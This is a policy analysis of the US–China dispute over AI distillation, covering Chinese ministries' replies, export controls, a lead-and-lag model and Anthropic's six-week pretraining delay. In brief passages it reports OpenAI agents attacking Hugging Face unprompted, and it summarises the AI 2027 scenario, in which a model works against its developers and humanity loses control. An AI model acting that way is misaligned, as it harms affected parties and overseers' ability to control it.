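The best evidence that the controls have worked is a Business Times article of 26 November. It cites two people familiar with the matter, who said that Z.AI, also called Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind. One of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

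Moonshot, by contrast, had no reported delays. According to people familiar with the matter, it expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. This is a worst-case forecast, and a licensing rule would not necessarily cut off every source.

The article concludes from these details that the companies' defences "have slowed Chinese AI development". For distillation, that conclusion depends on one anonymous person's explanation of why one model was late. The person may work for Z.AI, invest in it or supply it, and each role would give a different view of what went wrong. Someone inside the company might prefer to blame American restrictions for an engineering problem. But a Chinese lab has little to gain from revealing how badly it needed American outputs, which makes the explanation more believable.

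GLM-5.5 could also be late because training a much larger model is difficult, with or without distilled data. It has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4's 750 billion. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 three days before the article appeared, and says a new design makes it as good as models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is even roughly true, the lab is still making progress.

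The overseas computing rule had been in force for only a week, so it can't explain much of the delay so far. The same source thought the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In an early sign that the rule was affecting business, The Business Times also reported that data centres in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The Information described a squeeze that month, with the government restricting chips and American companies restricting access to their models.

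The reported delay is consistent with both views of how much distillation matters. Beren expected Chinese labs to manage without American outputs, but less efficiently, which could explain a delay of a few months on one model. CNAS thought the outputs would be harder to replace, so on its view the delays should get longer and affect more labs. Moonshot's next major model, the successor to Kimi K3, would be due around January 2027 on the company's usual schedule. Its timing may help show which view is right, but chips and outputs are both harder to get, so it won't be easy to tell which shortage caused a delay.

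## How has China answered the accusations?

The Chinese government calls the distillation charge groundless. It also says distillation is normal and American companies do it too. It has threatened countermeasures if Washington punishes Chinese labs. Its main policy step is a draft list of export controls on AI technology, published in October 2026 and probably motivated more by China's own security worries than by the American accusations.

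### What the ministries said

China first replied officially on 24 April, the day after the White House released NSTM-4. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the allegations "groundless" and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026*). He didn't defend distillation, accuse American companies of it or make any threats.

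In May, the state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded to the State Department's cable with *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026), which described the cable as preparation for further action against China.

China's Ministry of Commerce also responded after the White House accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. DW (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said financial sanctions and the Entity List were both options. Moonshot denied that K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited original changes to the model's architecture. On 27 July, the ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" in its *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. It argued that Chinese and American models had come out at nearly the same time and that some Chinese models were already ahead in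 certain skills. Neither point rules out some distillation late in a model's training.

China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply on 9 September, a day after the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory. The table compares that reply, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), with the earlier statements and with the foreign ministry's comments that day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*.

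| Date | Ministry | On the charge | On distillation in general | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Foreign | "groundless" | Nothing | None |
| 27 July | Commerce | Without factual basis or legal grounding | Many American companies have distilled Chinese models | "all necessary measures" against any action that does substantive harm |
| 9 September | Commerce | "neither a factual nor a legal basis" | A neutral method and "a common practice" | Countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies on the pretext of distillation |
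| 9 September | Foreign | "false allegations" | Nothing | None |

China's response hardened between April and September mostly because the commerce ministry, which would run many of the countermeasures, took over the argument. The foreign ministry was, if anything, milder in September, when it asked for more cooperation.

### Groundless, or normal?

CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the July statement flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. The September statement is easier to read as consistent because the ministry put "industrial-scale" in quotation marks. It could mean that Chinese companies distill as everyone does, but not in the way the Americans describe.

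That reading doesn't explain the fake accounts, which the ministry didn't mention. It came closest when it complained that some American companies abuse their position by putting "broad geographic restrictions" in their user agreements. The Chinese text calls these 霸王条款 ("overlord clauses"), a common name for one-sided contract terms that customers can't negotiate. It is reasonable to question whether a company should exclude a whole country's businesses, but that argument is mostly useful to someone who has broken the restrictions.

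The denial is stronger on the law than on the facts. No American court has held that distilling a competitor's model is theft, but the ministry offered nothing to rebut Anthropic's accounts of methods, dates and numbers. Chen and Li complained in the state-run Global Times that the advisory came without evidence. The agencies did describe tactics and name models, but they released no logs outsiders could check.

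On the double standard, the ministry said that American developers' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It gave no examples, but Nvidia's 2025 report on its Llama-Nemotron models describes training them on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia had permission, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation. Anthropic forbids its customers to do the same with Claude and doesn't sell to Chinese companies at all. The comparison shows that distillation isn't theft in itself, but NSTM-4 didn't claim it was, and the comparison doesn't answer the accusation that a lab gained access through disguised accounts.

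The July statement also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. The start-ups were worried about losing cheap models, and their letter is not evidence of how Moonshot trained K3.

### What Chinese scholars add

Fudan University's May commentary, *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), makes the most detailed Chinese argument. It accuses Washington of "pan-securitization", or treating a technical and commercial dispute as a national security issue. Liu Wei, an academic at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, made much the same complaint to Chen and Li, and said the US was looking to justify more sanctions.

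Fudan's better examples of a double standard are Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chatbots from Stanford and Berkeley. Their developers fine-tuned open models on text from OpenAI's models, and few people called it stealing. These small academic projects are a poor comparison for 151 million exchanges, but they show that American researchers considered the method ordinary before Chinese companies were accused of using it.

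Another of its examples, the Cursor model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, is weaker because building on published weights isn't distillation. It was still embarrassing for Cursor, since developers found Kimi's name in an internal model label before the company admitted the connection.

Fudan argues that distilling a model's outputs can't transfer its architecture or efficiency, and that DeepSeek and Qwen have made real advances in both. This is right, and it rebuts the claim that Chinese models are copies, but outputs from American models could still have improved particular skills. Fudan also cites the Chinese models' popularity as evidence, which is irrelevant because developers choose a model for its price and quality, wherever its training data came from.

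The commentary also concedes two points that the ministries avoid. It accepts that distillation "can indeed serve as a shortcut for model training", and it expects the American crackdown to raise costs in the late stages of training and leave "a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data". That gap could open only if Chinese developers had been getting a useful amount of such data from American models. The Fudan commentary names no company and admits no misconduct, but its view of distillation's effect is fairly close to that of Lambert and Beren, who think the data is helpful and replaceable.

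In explaining American motives, the Fudan commentary says companies that spend billions on a training run fear competitors who can acquire similar capabilities cheaply through distillation. But they have less to fear if distillation adds as little as the commentary suggests elsewhere.

### The October export controls

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies at once, including those already under way.

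The AI part sorts exports roughly as follows. The details come from the commerce ministry's Q&A, published by 央视新闻 as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the announcement in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), and a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

| Proposed treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI that writes and mutates malicious code; models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category; high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
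| Licence | Models trained on "important data", the next category down; AI that helps find software vulnerabilities; other agents above a performance threshold |
| Automatic licence | Releasing technology as open source; running a Chinese company's own computing centre abroad; having chips made abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
| Outside the controls | Access to a model through a programming interface, website or app; small versions that run on a user's device; technology already public through open-source release or academic papers |

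Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would therefore count as an export, but selling its answers over the internet would not. The practical effect looks small so far. A week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. It said the AI items were meant to keep the technology under human control and to stop hostile groups from using it to attack sensitive systems. It noted that other major economies also have export controls, but mentioned neither distillation nor the United States. Chinese analysts gave a further reason in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They said China used to import most of its technology but now exports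 some as well, so it has know-how of its own to lose.

Governments don't always give their real reasons, and the draft may have been retaliation. But when China's commerce ministry retaliates, it usually says so. In June it restricted exports to 10 American entities and took measures against 46 American companies in government procurement. *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference June 25, 2026* (2026) describes these steps as a response to Washington's list of "Chinese military companies". *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on Countermeasures Against the U.S. Federal Communications Commission*, from August, likewise names the American measures China was answering.

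The contents of the draft don't look like retaliation either. Twelve of the items concern solar power. The draft also leaves foreigners free to query Chinese models and keep the answers, which is all an American company would need to distill them. A government retaliating for the distillation accusations would probably have restricted that access first.

According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, so the Moonshot accusation and the September advisory cannot have prompted it, but Anthropic's February announcement or NSTM-4 could have. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Trivium China, a research firm, said at the time that Beijing was weighing the competitiveness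 of its models against security risks. The October draft is milder than the limits reportedly discussed, and two lawyers who took part in the consultation told Yuyuan Tantian that the companies' concerns had shaped it.

AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of systems like Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing. Of the American developments, this one may best explain the ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code and the licences for tools that find vulnerabilities. Both measures fit a worry about hacking much better than they fit a dispute over training data.

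### Travel and American models

In early 2025, before the 2026 accusations, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might give away confidential information, or that the US might detain them and use them in negotiations. American labs also fear that their own staff will give away confidential information. The fear of detention is about American intentions, so the travel warning shows at least some of the suspicion that a spiral needs.

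China restricted American chatbots before the dispute over DeepSeek. In February 2023, *Nikkei Asia* reported that regulators, concerned about uncensored answers rather than distillation, had told large technology companies not to offer ChatGPT to the public.

### At the leaders' meetings

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open government talks on AI, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026). In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. AsiaOne's account of these efforts also mentions an agreement to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but it does not mention distillation.

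It is unclear whether the two presidents discussed distillation. The commerce ministry seems to have wanted lower-level officials to discuss it, since its September statement offered "constructive and professional discussions" through the new dialogue in the same paragraph as the threat of countermeasures.

### Is it a spiral?

People who worry about an AI race often describe a spiral, in which each side protects itself and the other takes the protection as proof of hostility. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the general idea in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Tighter rules in both countries are not enough to show a spiral, because each step has to help cause the next. Chinese officials would have to read an American protective step as hostile and do something they would not otherwise have done, and American officials would then have to treat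 that response as a reason for a further step.

Chinese officials have read American measures as hostile. NSTM-4 promised to help American companies defend themselves, but China's foreign ministry called the accusations behind it an attack on the country's progress. The commerce ministry took the September advisory as evidence of "technological hegemony", though much of it is advice on blocking fake accounts. Talk of an AI race reinforces this hostile reading. Chen and Li quote Bessent as saying "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and present the remark as a sign of American anxiety.

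It is much harder to find actions that followed from these readings:

| Step | Reason given | Fit with a spiral over distillation |
|---|---|---|
| China's warnings of July and September 2026 | American threats and accusations over distillation | Good, but these are only words |
| China's trade measures of June and August | American lists and restrictions on other subjects | Retaliation, but not over distillation |
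| China's draft export controls, 16 October | Security, misuse and routine revision | Weak |
| American sanctions over Ding's theft, 19 October | Theft of Google's trade secrets | None |
| American rule on overseas computing power, 19 November | Chinese companies' use of chips they can't import | None stated |

The order of the dates in the last three rows doesn't show that one event caused the next. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist, warned after the draft came out that the US might soon retaliate. The sanctions came three days after the announcement, but they followed from a conviction and a law that had nothing to do with Chinese export policy. The November rule closed a gap that officials would have had reason to close anyway.

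Jervis's model also fits the start of this dispute badly. In a pure spiral, both sides want only security and misread each other. If the labs distilled Claude through fake accounts, as the evidence strongly suggests, Anthropic did not misread a defensive act when it blocked them. Any misreading comes later, when American officials attribute the companies' conduct to the Chinese state and Chinese officials interpret a defence against particular companies as an attempt to hold back the country.

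Both governments have also passed up chances to escalate. Washington delayed putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, reportedly to avoid raising tensions. Beijing made its threats conditional and exempted most ordinary business from its draft. Its foreign ministry said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*. The dialogue and the incident channel date from the same month as the advisory, which evidently didn't prevent them. The two countries also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods around the time of Xi's visit to the US. Unofficial contacts have lasted longer, with Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington holding 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019.

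Some of this restraint may be about trade and could end with the trade truce. The September threat is also untested, because the US hasn't yet penalised a Chinese lab for distillation. If it did, Beijing could answer with measures that named the penalty, as it did with the military companies list in June. The dispute would become a spiral if American officials then cited that answer as grounds for the next round of controls.

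## Do these incidents make anyone develop AI faster, and should they?

Reports of theft have led mostly to demands for secrecy and tighter controls. The loudest calls to develop AI faster came in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, and they were about how good and cheap the model was. Nobody has shown that an AI company spent more or trained sooner because a competitor had copied its work. The clearest schedule change with a stated link to theft is a delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026.

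Whether a leak should make the leader hurry depends on how the follower keeps up. If the follower mostly copies, going faster gives it more to copy. Stopping the copying won't help much if the follower mostly does its own research, and delay is more dangerous in that case.

### The calls for speed after R1

Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, because investors doubted that AI would need so many of its chips. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before. President Trump told House Republicans that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, but added that cheaper methods could also be good for American companies.

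David Sacks made his distillation accusation on television after all this, so it can't have caused the alarm. The accusation may even have calmed people a little, because if DeepSeek had copied OpenAI, it was less capable on its own than R1 suggested.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on X to "pull up some releases". The company launched its o3-mini model four days later, but it had already said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January. The launch is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI changed its schedule, though it may have moved other releases.

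Most of the big spending plans came too early to be a response to R1. Microsoft announced $80 billion for data centres on 3 January, before R1 was released. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, the day after the release, but a project that size takes more than a day to plan. Meta gave a figure of up to $65 billion three days later. Alphabet and Amazon announced bigger budgets in early February, when R1 could have played some part, but their spending was already rising fast. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on 29 January that it was too early to say what R1 meant for Meta's spending. R1 did not lead the companies to make the spending cuts that Nvidia's shareholders had feared.

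Government policy had already turned towards speed. Trump had campaigned on repealing President Biden's executive order on AI, and he repealed it on the day DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI then cited DeepSeek in its March 2025 proposals to the White House, writing that the company "shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". It asked for relief from state AI laws, faster permits for infrastructure, and copyright protection. OpenAI had been complaining about distillation since January, but its argument about a narrowing lead did not depend on whether DeepSeek had copied anything.

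The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It proposes more than 90 actions, and its first part is about accelerating innovation, mostly by removing rules. Theft gets little attention. One recommendation is for government agencies to help AI developers protect their work from hackers and insiders, but the plan doesn't cite theft as a reason to build faster.

By 2026 the companies had made detailed accusations of distillation, so calls to develop AI faster in response to copying should be easier to find. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, comes closest. It calls distillation "systematic industrial espionage" and argues that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also calls for democracies to adopt AI faster, and in June Trump's memorandum to the national security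 agencies told them to use AI faster and protect it better. Both requests concern using AI more widely rather than training stronger models sooner. Anthropic also warned that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper precautions.

The officials who prosecuted Ding talked about a race, but they were seeking a conviction. Historians can debate how much a spy's confession hastened the American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, but no comparable decision has followed an AI leak.

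### Secrecy and speed in the same argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known argument for both faster AI development and tighter security in June 2024. *Situational Awareness* is a series of essays predicting that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and then improve itself very quickly. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build enormous data centres at home and eventually run a government AI project. He also thought the labs were close to giving their secrets away, and cited Ding's arrest three months earlier as evidence that even Google's security was easy to get past.

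Aschenbrenner worried more about the theft of research ideas than of model weights, at least in the short run, because a thief could use the ideas to train its own models. He admitted that tight security would slow American companies down. A 10% slowdown might hurt a single company against its competitors, he argued, but the country would be better off if every company accepted it, because 90% of the progress kept secret would give the US a larger lead than all of it shared with a rival.

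That makes him a poor source to cite for the view that leaks are a reason to rush. He wanted speed because he expected superintelligence to determine who held power, and he would have wanted it even if nobody had stolen anything. The leaks gave him a reason for secrecy, and he was willing to give up some speed for it. He also wanted a long lead partly so that developers could use some of that time to work on safety.

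*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes another way a theft could matter. Early in 2027, Chinese agents steal the weights of an advanced model from a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The American government tightens OpenBrain's security and launches cyberattacks on the Chinese lab. Later that year, OpenBrain's staff find signs that a newer model is working against them. The committee that oversees the company has to decide whether to stop using the newer model when the Chinese lab is only about two months behind. The scenario has two endings, one in which the committee keeps using the model and humanity loses control, and another in which it slows down.

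In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is already going as fast as it can before the theft, so nobody needs to be persuaded to speed up. The theft does harm by reducing the time in which the company could have stopped. This seems more plausible than a leak causing a burst of new investment, but the scenario is only a guess at what might happen.

### How far behind are the Chinese labs?

Most of these arguments depend on the US having a longer lead over China than it does. The best estimates for late 2026 range from about three to seven months, depending on the test.

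Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. He took the score of each open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Other estimates use other tests:

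| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models on a general index, averaged from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with closed models, on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |

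Through most of 2025, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability, so the Chinese models have been catching up on its tests.

A lag like Raschka's also grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then. Someone can therefore make China appear to be falling behind or catching up by choosing to measure just before or just after a Chinese release.

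By the same method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. The model that caused the panic was therefore further from the frontier than some later models, which fits the idea that people were reacting to surprise and to the price. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, however, found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. It also found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

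None of these estimates measures the gap between the two countries exactly. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have started keeping their best models closed, which would make the true gap shorter. American companies also have unreleased models, and Raschka notes that they may have reached these scores earlier in private, which would make the gap longer.

### A simple model of lead and lag

A small piece of algebra helps to separate security from speed. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not a forecast.

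Suppose the leader's capability grows at a rate v. The follower's grows at its own rate u, plus an amount that depends on how much there is to copy. Call the gap between them G. If copying adds c times the gap, then:

leader's speed = v

follower's speed = u + cG

change in the gap = v − u − cG

Copying here means everything the follower learns from the leader, including published research, former employees, distillation and stolen files. As the gap widens there is more to learn, so the follower speeds up. The gap stops changing when the two speeds are equal:

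G = (v − u)/c

Dividing by v turns this into time, the number of years since the leader was where the follower is now:

lag = (1 − u/v)/c

One unit of capability is what the leader now gains in a year, so v = 1. Suppose the follower gains half a unit a year without copying, and c = 1, which means that copying alone would close about 63% of a fixed gap in a year. The lag is then six months. The table shows how the lag changes when one or two of these numbers change.

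| Change | v | u | c | Lag in the long run | Speed of both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 1 |
| The leader doubles its speed | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 months | 2 |
| Copying becomes half as effective | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 1 |
| The follower's own research slows by half | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 9 months | 1 |
| Copying halves, but the follower's own research speeds up by half | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 6 months | 1 |

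Doubling the leader's speed lengthens the lead by only three months, and the follower eventually goes twice as fast too. Halving the copying lengthens the lead by six months without speeding anyone up. The follower slows down for a while, then returns to its old speed, further behind than before.

However fast the leader goes, the lag also can't exceed 1/c, which is a year in this example, because u/v can't fall below zero. A leader that wants a lag of more than a year has to reduce the copying.

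Suppose that, at present speeds, the leader will reach some dangerous level of hacking ability in a year and the follower in 18 months. If the leader doubles its speed today, it gets there in 6 months and the follower in about 13. If better security halves copying today instead, the leader still takes a year and the follower takes nearly 22 months. So if the worry is about China having such a model at all, going faster brings the date forward by about five months, while better security pushes it back by almost four.

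Aschenbrenner's trade of some speed for better security also favors the leader. If security slows the leader by 10% but halves the copying, the follower's lag grows from 6 months to almost 11.

Halving all copying would be hard, though. A company can hide its reasoning traces and guard its weights, but rivals can still learn from published papers. If leaks and distillation account for only a quarter of c, stopping them completely would lengthen the lag from six months to eight. Nobody has measured distillation's share of Chinese progress, so we don't know how much of c security can eliminate.

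### When the rival can advance alone

The example assumed that the follower gets half its progress from its own research. That assumption matters more than anything else in the model, and we can't test it from the lag alone. All three followers below are four months behind the leader today. The other columns give the lag after one year, first if the leader doubles its speed and then if copying becomes half as effective.

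| Follower | u | c | Lag now | After a year of doubled speed | After a year of halved copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only copies | 0 | 3 | 4 months | 3.9 months | 7.1 months |
| Does half alone | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 months | 5.1 months | 6.1 months |
| Does nine-tenths alone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4 months | 7.2 months | 4.6 months |

Developing AI faster is useless against a rival that only copies, while better security works quickly. Speed helps more than security if the rival does nearly everything itself. This comparison ignores how hard each option is, and doubling the speed of AI research may be much harder or much easier than halving the copying. But it shows an inconsistency in a common argument. Someone who says that Chinese labs depend on American models has a good case for stopping distillation but a poor one for racing. The case for racing is stronger if those labs don't need American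 models at all.

A pause also does more lasting damage to the lead when the rival is independent. If the follower copies nothing and matches the leader's speed, a six-week pause permanently shortens the lead by six weeks. In the first example, a complete stop of six weeks would shrink the gap from six months' worth of the leader's progress to about 4.7, but the leader would regain most of the loss over the following year because a follower with less to copy slows down. If u is greater than v, the follower will overtake the leader with or without copying, and waiting would be a serious mistake.

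David Feith of the Hudson Institute lists strengths that could help Chinese labs make progress on their own, including world-class engineers, plentiful energy and a state that can direct resources. DeepSeek's experiments with reinforcement learning show that a Chinese lab can find important methods for itself. But Feith expects computing power to be decisive, and China is short of it. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Tarun Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

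All this suggests that u is well below v now, but that could change. Controls could give Chinese companies a reason to find cheaper methods and build their own chips. In the model, halving the copying leaves the lag unchanged if the follower's own research rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If it rises to 0.9, the lag falls to under two and a half months, and the leader would have been better off not restricting copying.

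Anthropic answers that China began spending heavily on its chip industry years before the export controls, so the controls didn't create that effort. It also argues that finding better methods takes experiments, which require chips. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The point about experiments is good, and it means chip controls can hold down u while other measures reduce c. But Anthropic's argument is about how things have gone "so far", and a Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking would change the answer.

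Motivation could raise u as well. Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to overtake his own skills within a year. Liu wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since other companies would carry on without him, and that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One researcher's post can't show how Chinese labs make decisions, but it is a reminder that the follower fears losing too. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept any agreement on slowing AI that leaves it permanently in second place. A policy openly designed to keep it there gives it a strong reason to raise u.

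The model leaves out two things that favour speed. The first is the advantage of building a powerful system before others do. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had built something like Claude Mythos Preview before an American one, the Chinese state would have had first use of a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself. The second is that AI now helps to build AI, so v may rise with the leader's capability and a small lead may grow without extra effort.

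If being first matters a great deal, the finished weights are worth more to a thief. If AI speeds up research, a follower could use stolen weights to do research, which would speed up its own progress as well as close the gap. Security becomes more valuable in both cases, so neither is a simple argument for developing AI faster after a leak. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won.

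A lead also doesn't protect anyone from what the follower can already do. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that was six or seven months behind on hacking, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Amodei's delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Neither reason involves Chinese copying. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend.

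Amodei wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead, so his essay also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry attacked the plan. Some Americans thought it was too soft, an objection Leavy (2026) made in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

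In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had happened led to the decision, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

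A company that believes a rival is after its secrets, and has accused seven Chinese labs of taking what they could, chose to start its next model later. The risk of theft was only part of the reason, but the delay is still the opposite of what one would expect from the race narrative.

Amodei hasn't abandoned the idea of a race. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed the two governments' new channel for reporting incidents. Some people say that China makes caution impossible. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's reply is that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American lead is long enough for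 reasonable precautions. The essay backs three bills on chip controls. In the terms of the model, Amodei wants to hold down u and c so that he can accept a lower v.

The argument is consistent, but it depends on the American lead being as long as Amodei thinks. He wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Three days later, Raschka put the lead at about three months. Six weeks is a small part of a 12-month lead but nearly half of a three-month one.

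In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the modelling behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. He is more impressed by another of Amodei's experiments, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to improve the next one. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

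Lifland, by contrast, sees the short American lead as a reason to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, longer than any lead over China could last. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This fallback relies on slowing China to buy time.

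RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that better defences against distillation helped make the delay possible by making Anthropic and OpenAI less worried about China catching up. Amodei didn't give that as a reason, and the evidence that the defences have slowed Chinese labs is thin. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had reached a point in its normal cycle when it would have been doing other work anyway, which outsiders can't rule out.

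Rough numbers make the security half of the decision easier to judge. Suppose the lead is 26 weeks and theft of the finished weights would eliminate it. On security grounds alone, a delay that uses up six weeks of the lead is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that theft by more than 6/26, or 23 percentage points, which is a high bar. If Lifland is right that the delay would use up only two or three days, the threshold falls below two points. This calculation leaves out the benefit to alignment, which favors the delay, and the ground Anthropic might lose to OpenAI or Google, which counts against it. Amodei himself wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the most immediate reason for any one of them to hurry is competition from another American company.

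## What happened after earlier technology spy cases?

It is too early to know how the AI leaks will turn out, but the outcomes of three older American cases are known. The physicist Klaus Fuchs's confession to spying in 1950 helped speed up the hydrogen bomb programme, though its effect came later than popular histories suggest. The hunt for a Chinese spy at Los Alamos in 1999 led to tighter security but no new weapons. The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022, caught some real spies but also frightened many innocent scientists.

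### Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

Fuchs was a German-born British physicist who worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and gave the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. He signed a confession in London in late January 1950. Four days later President Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

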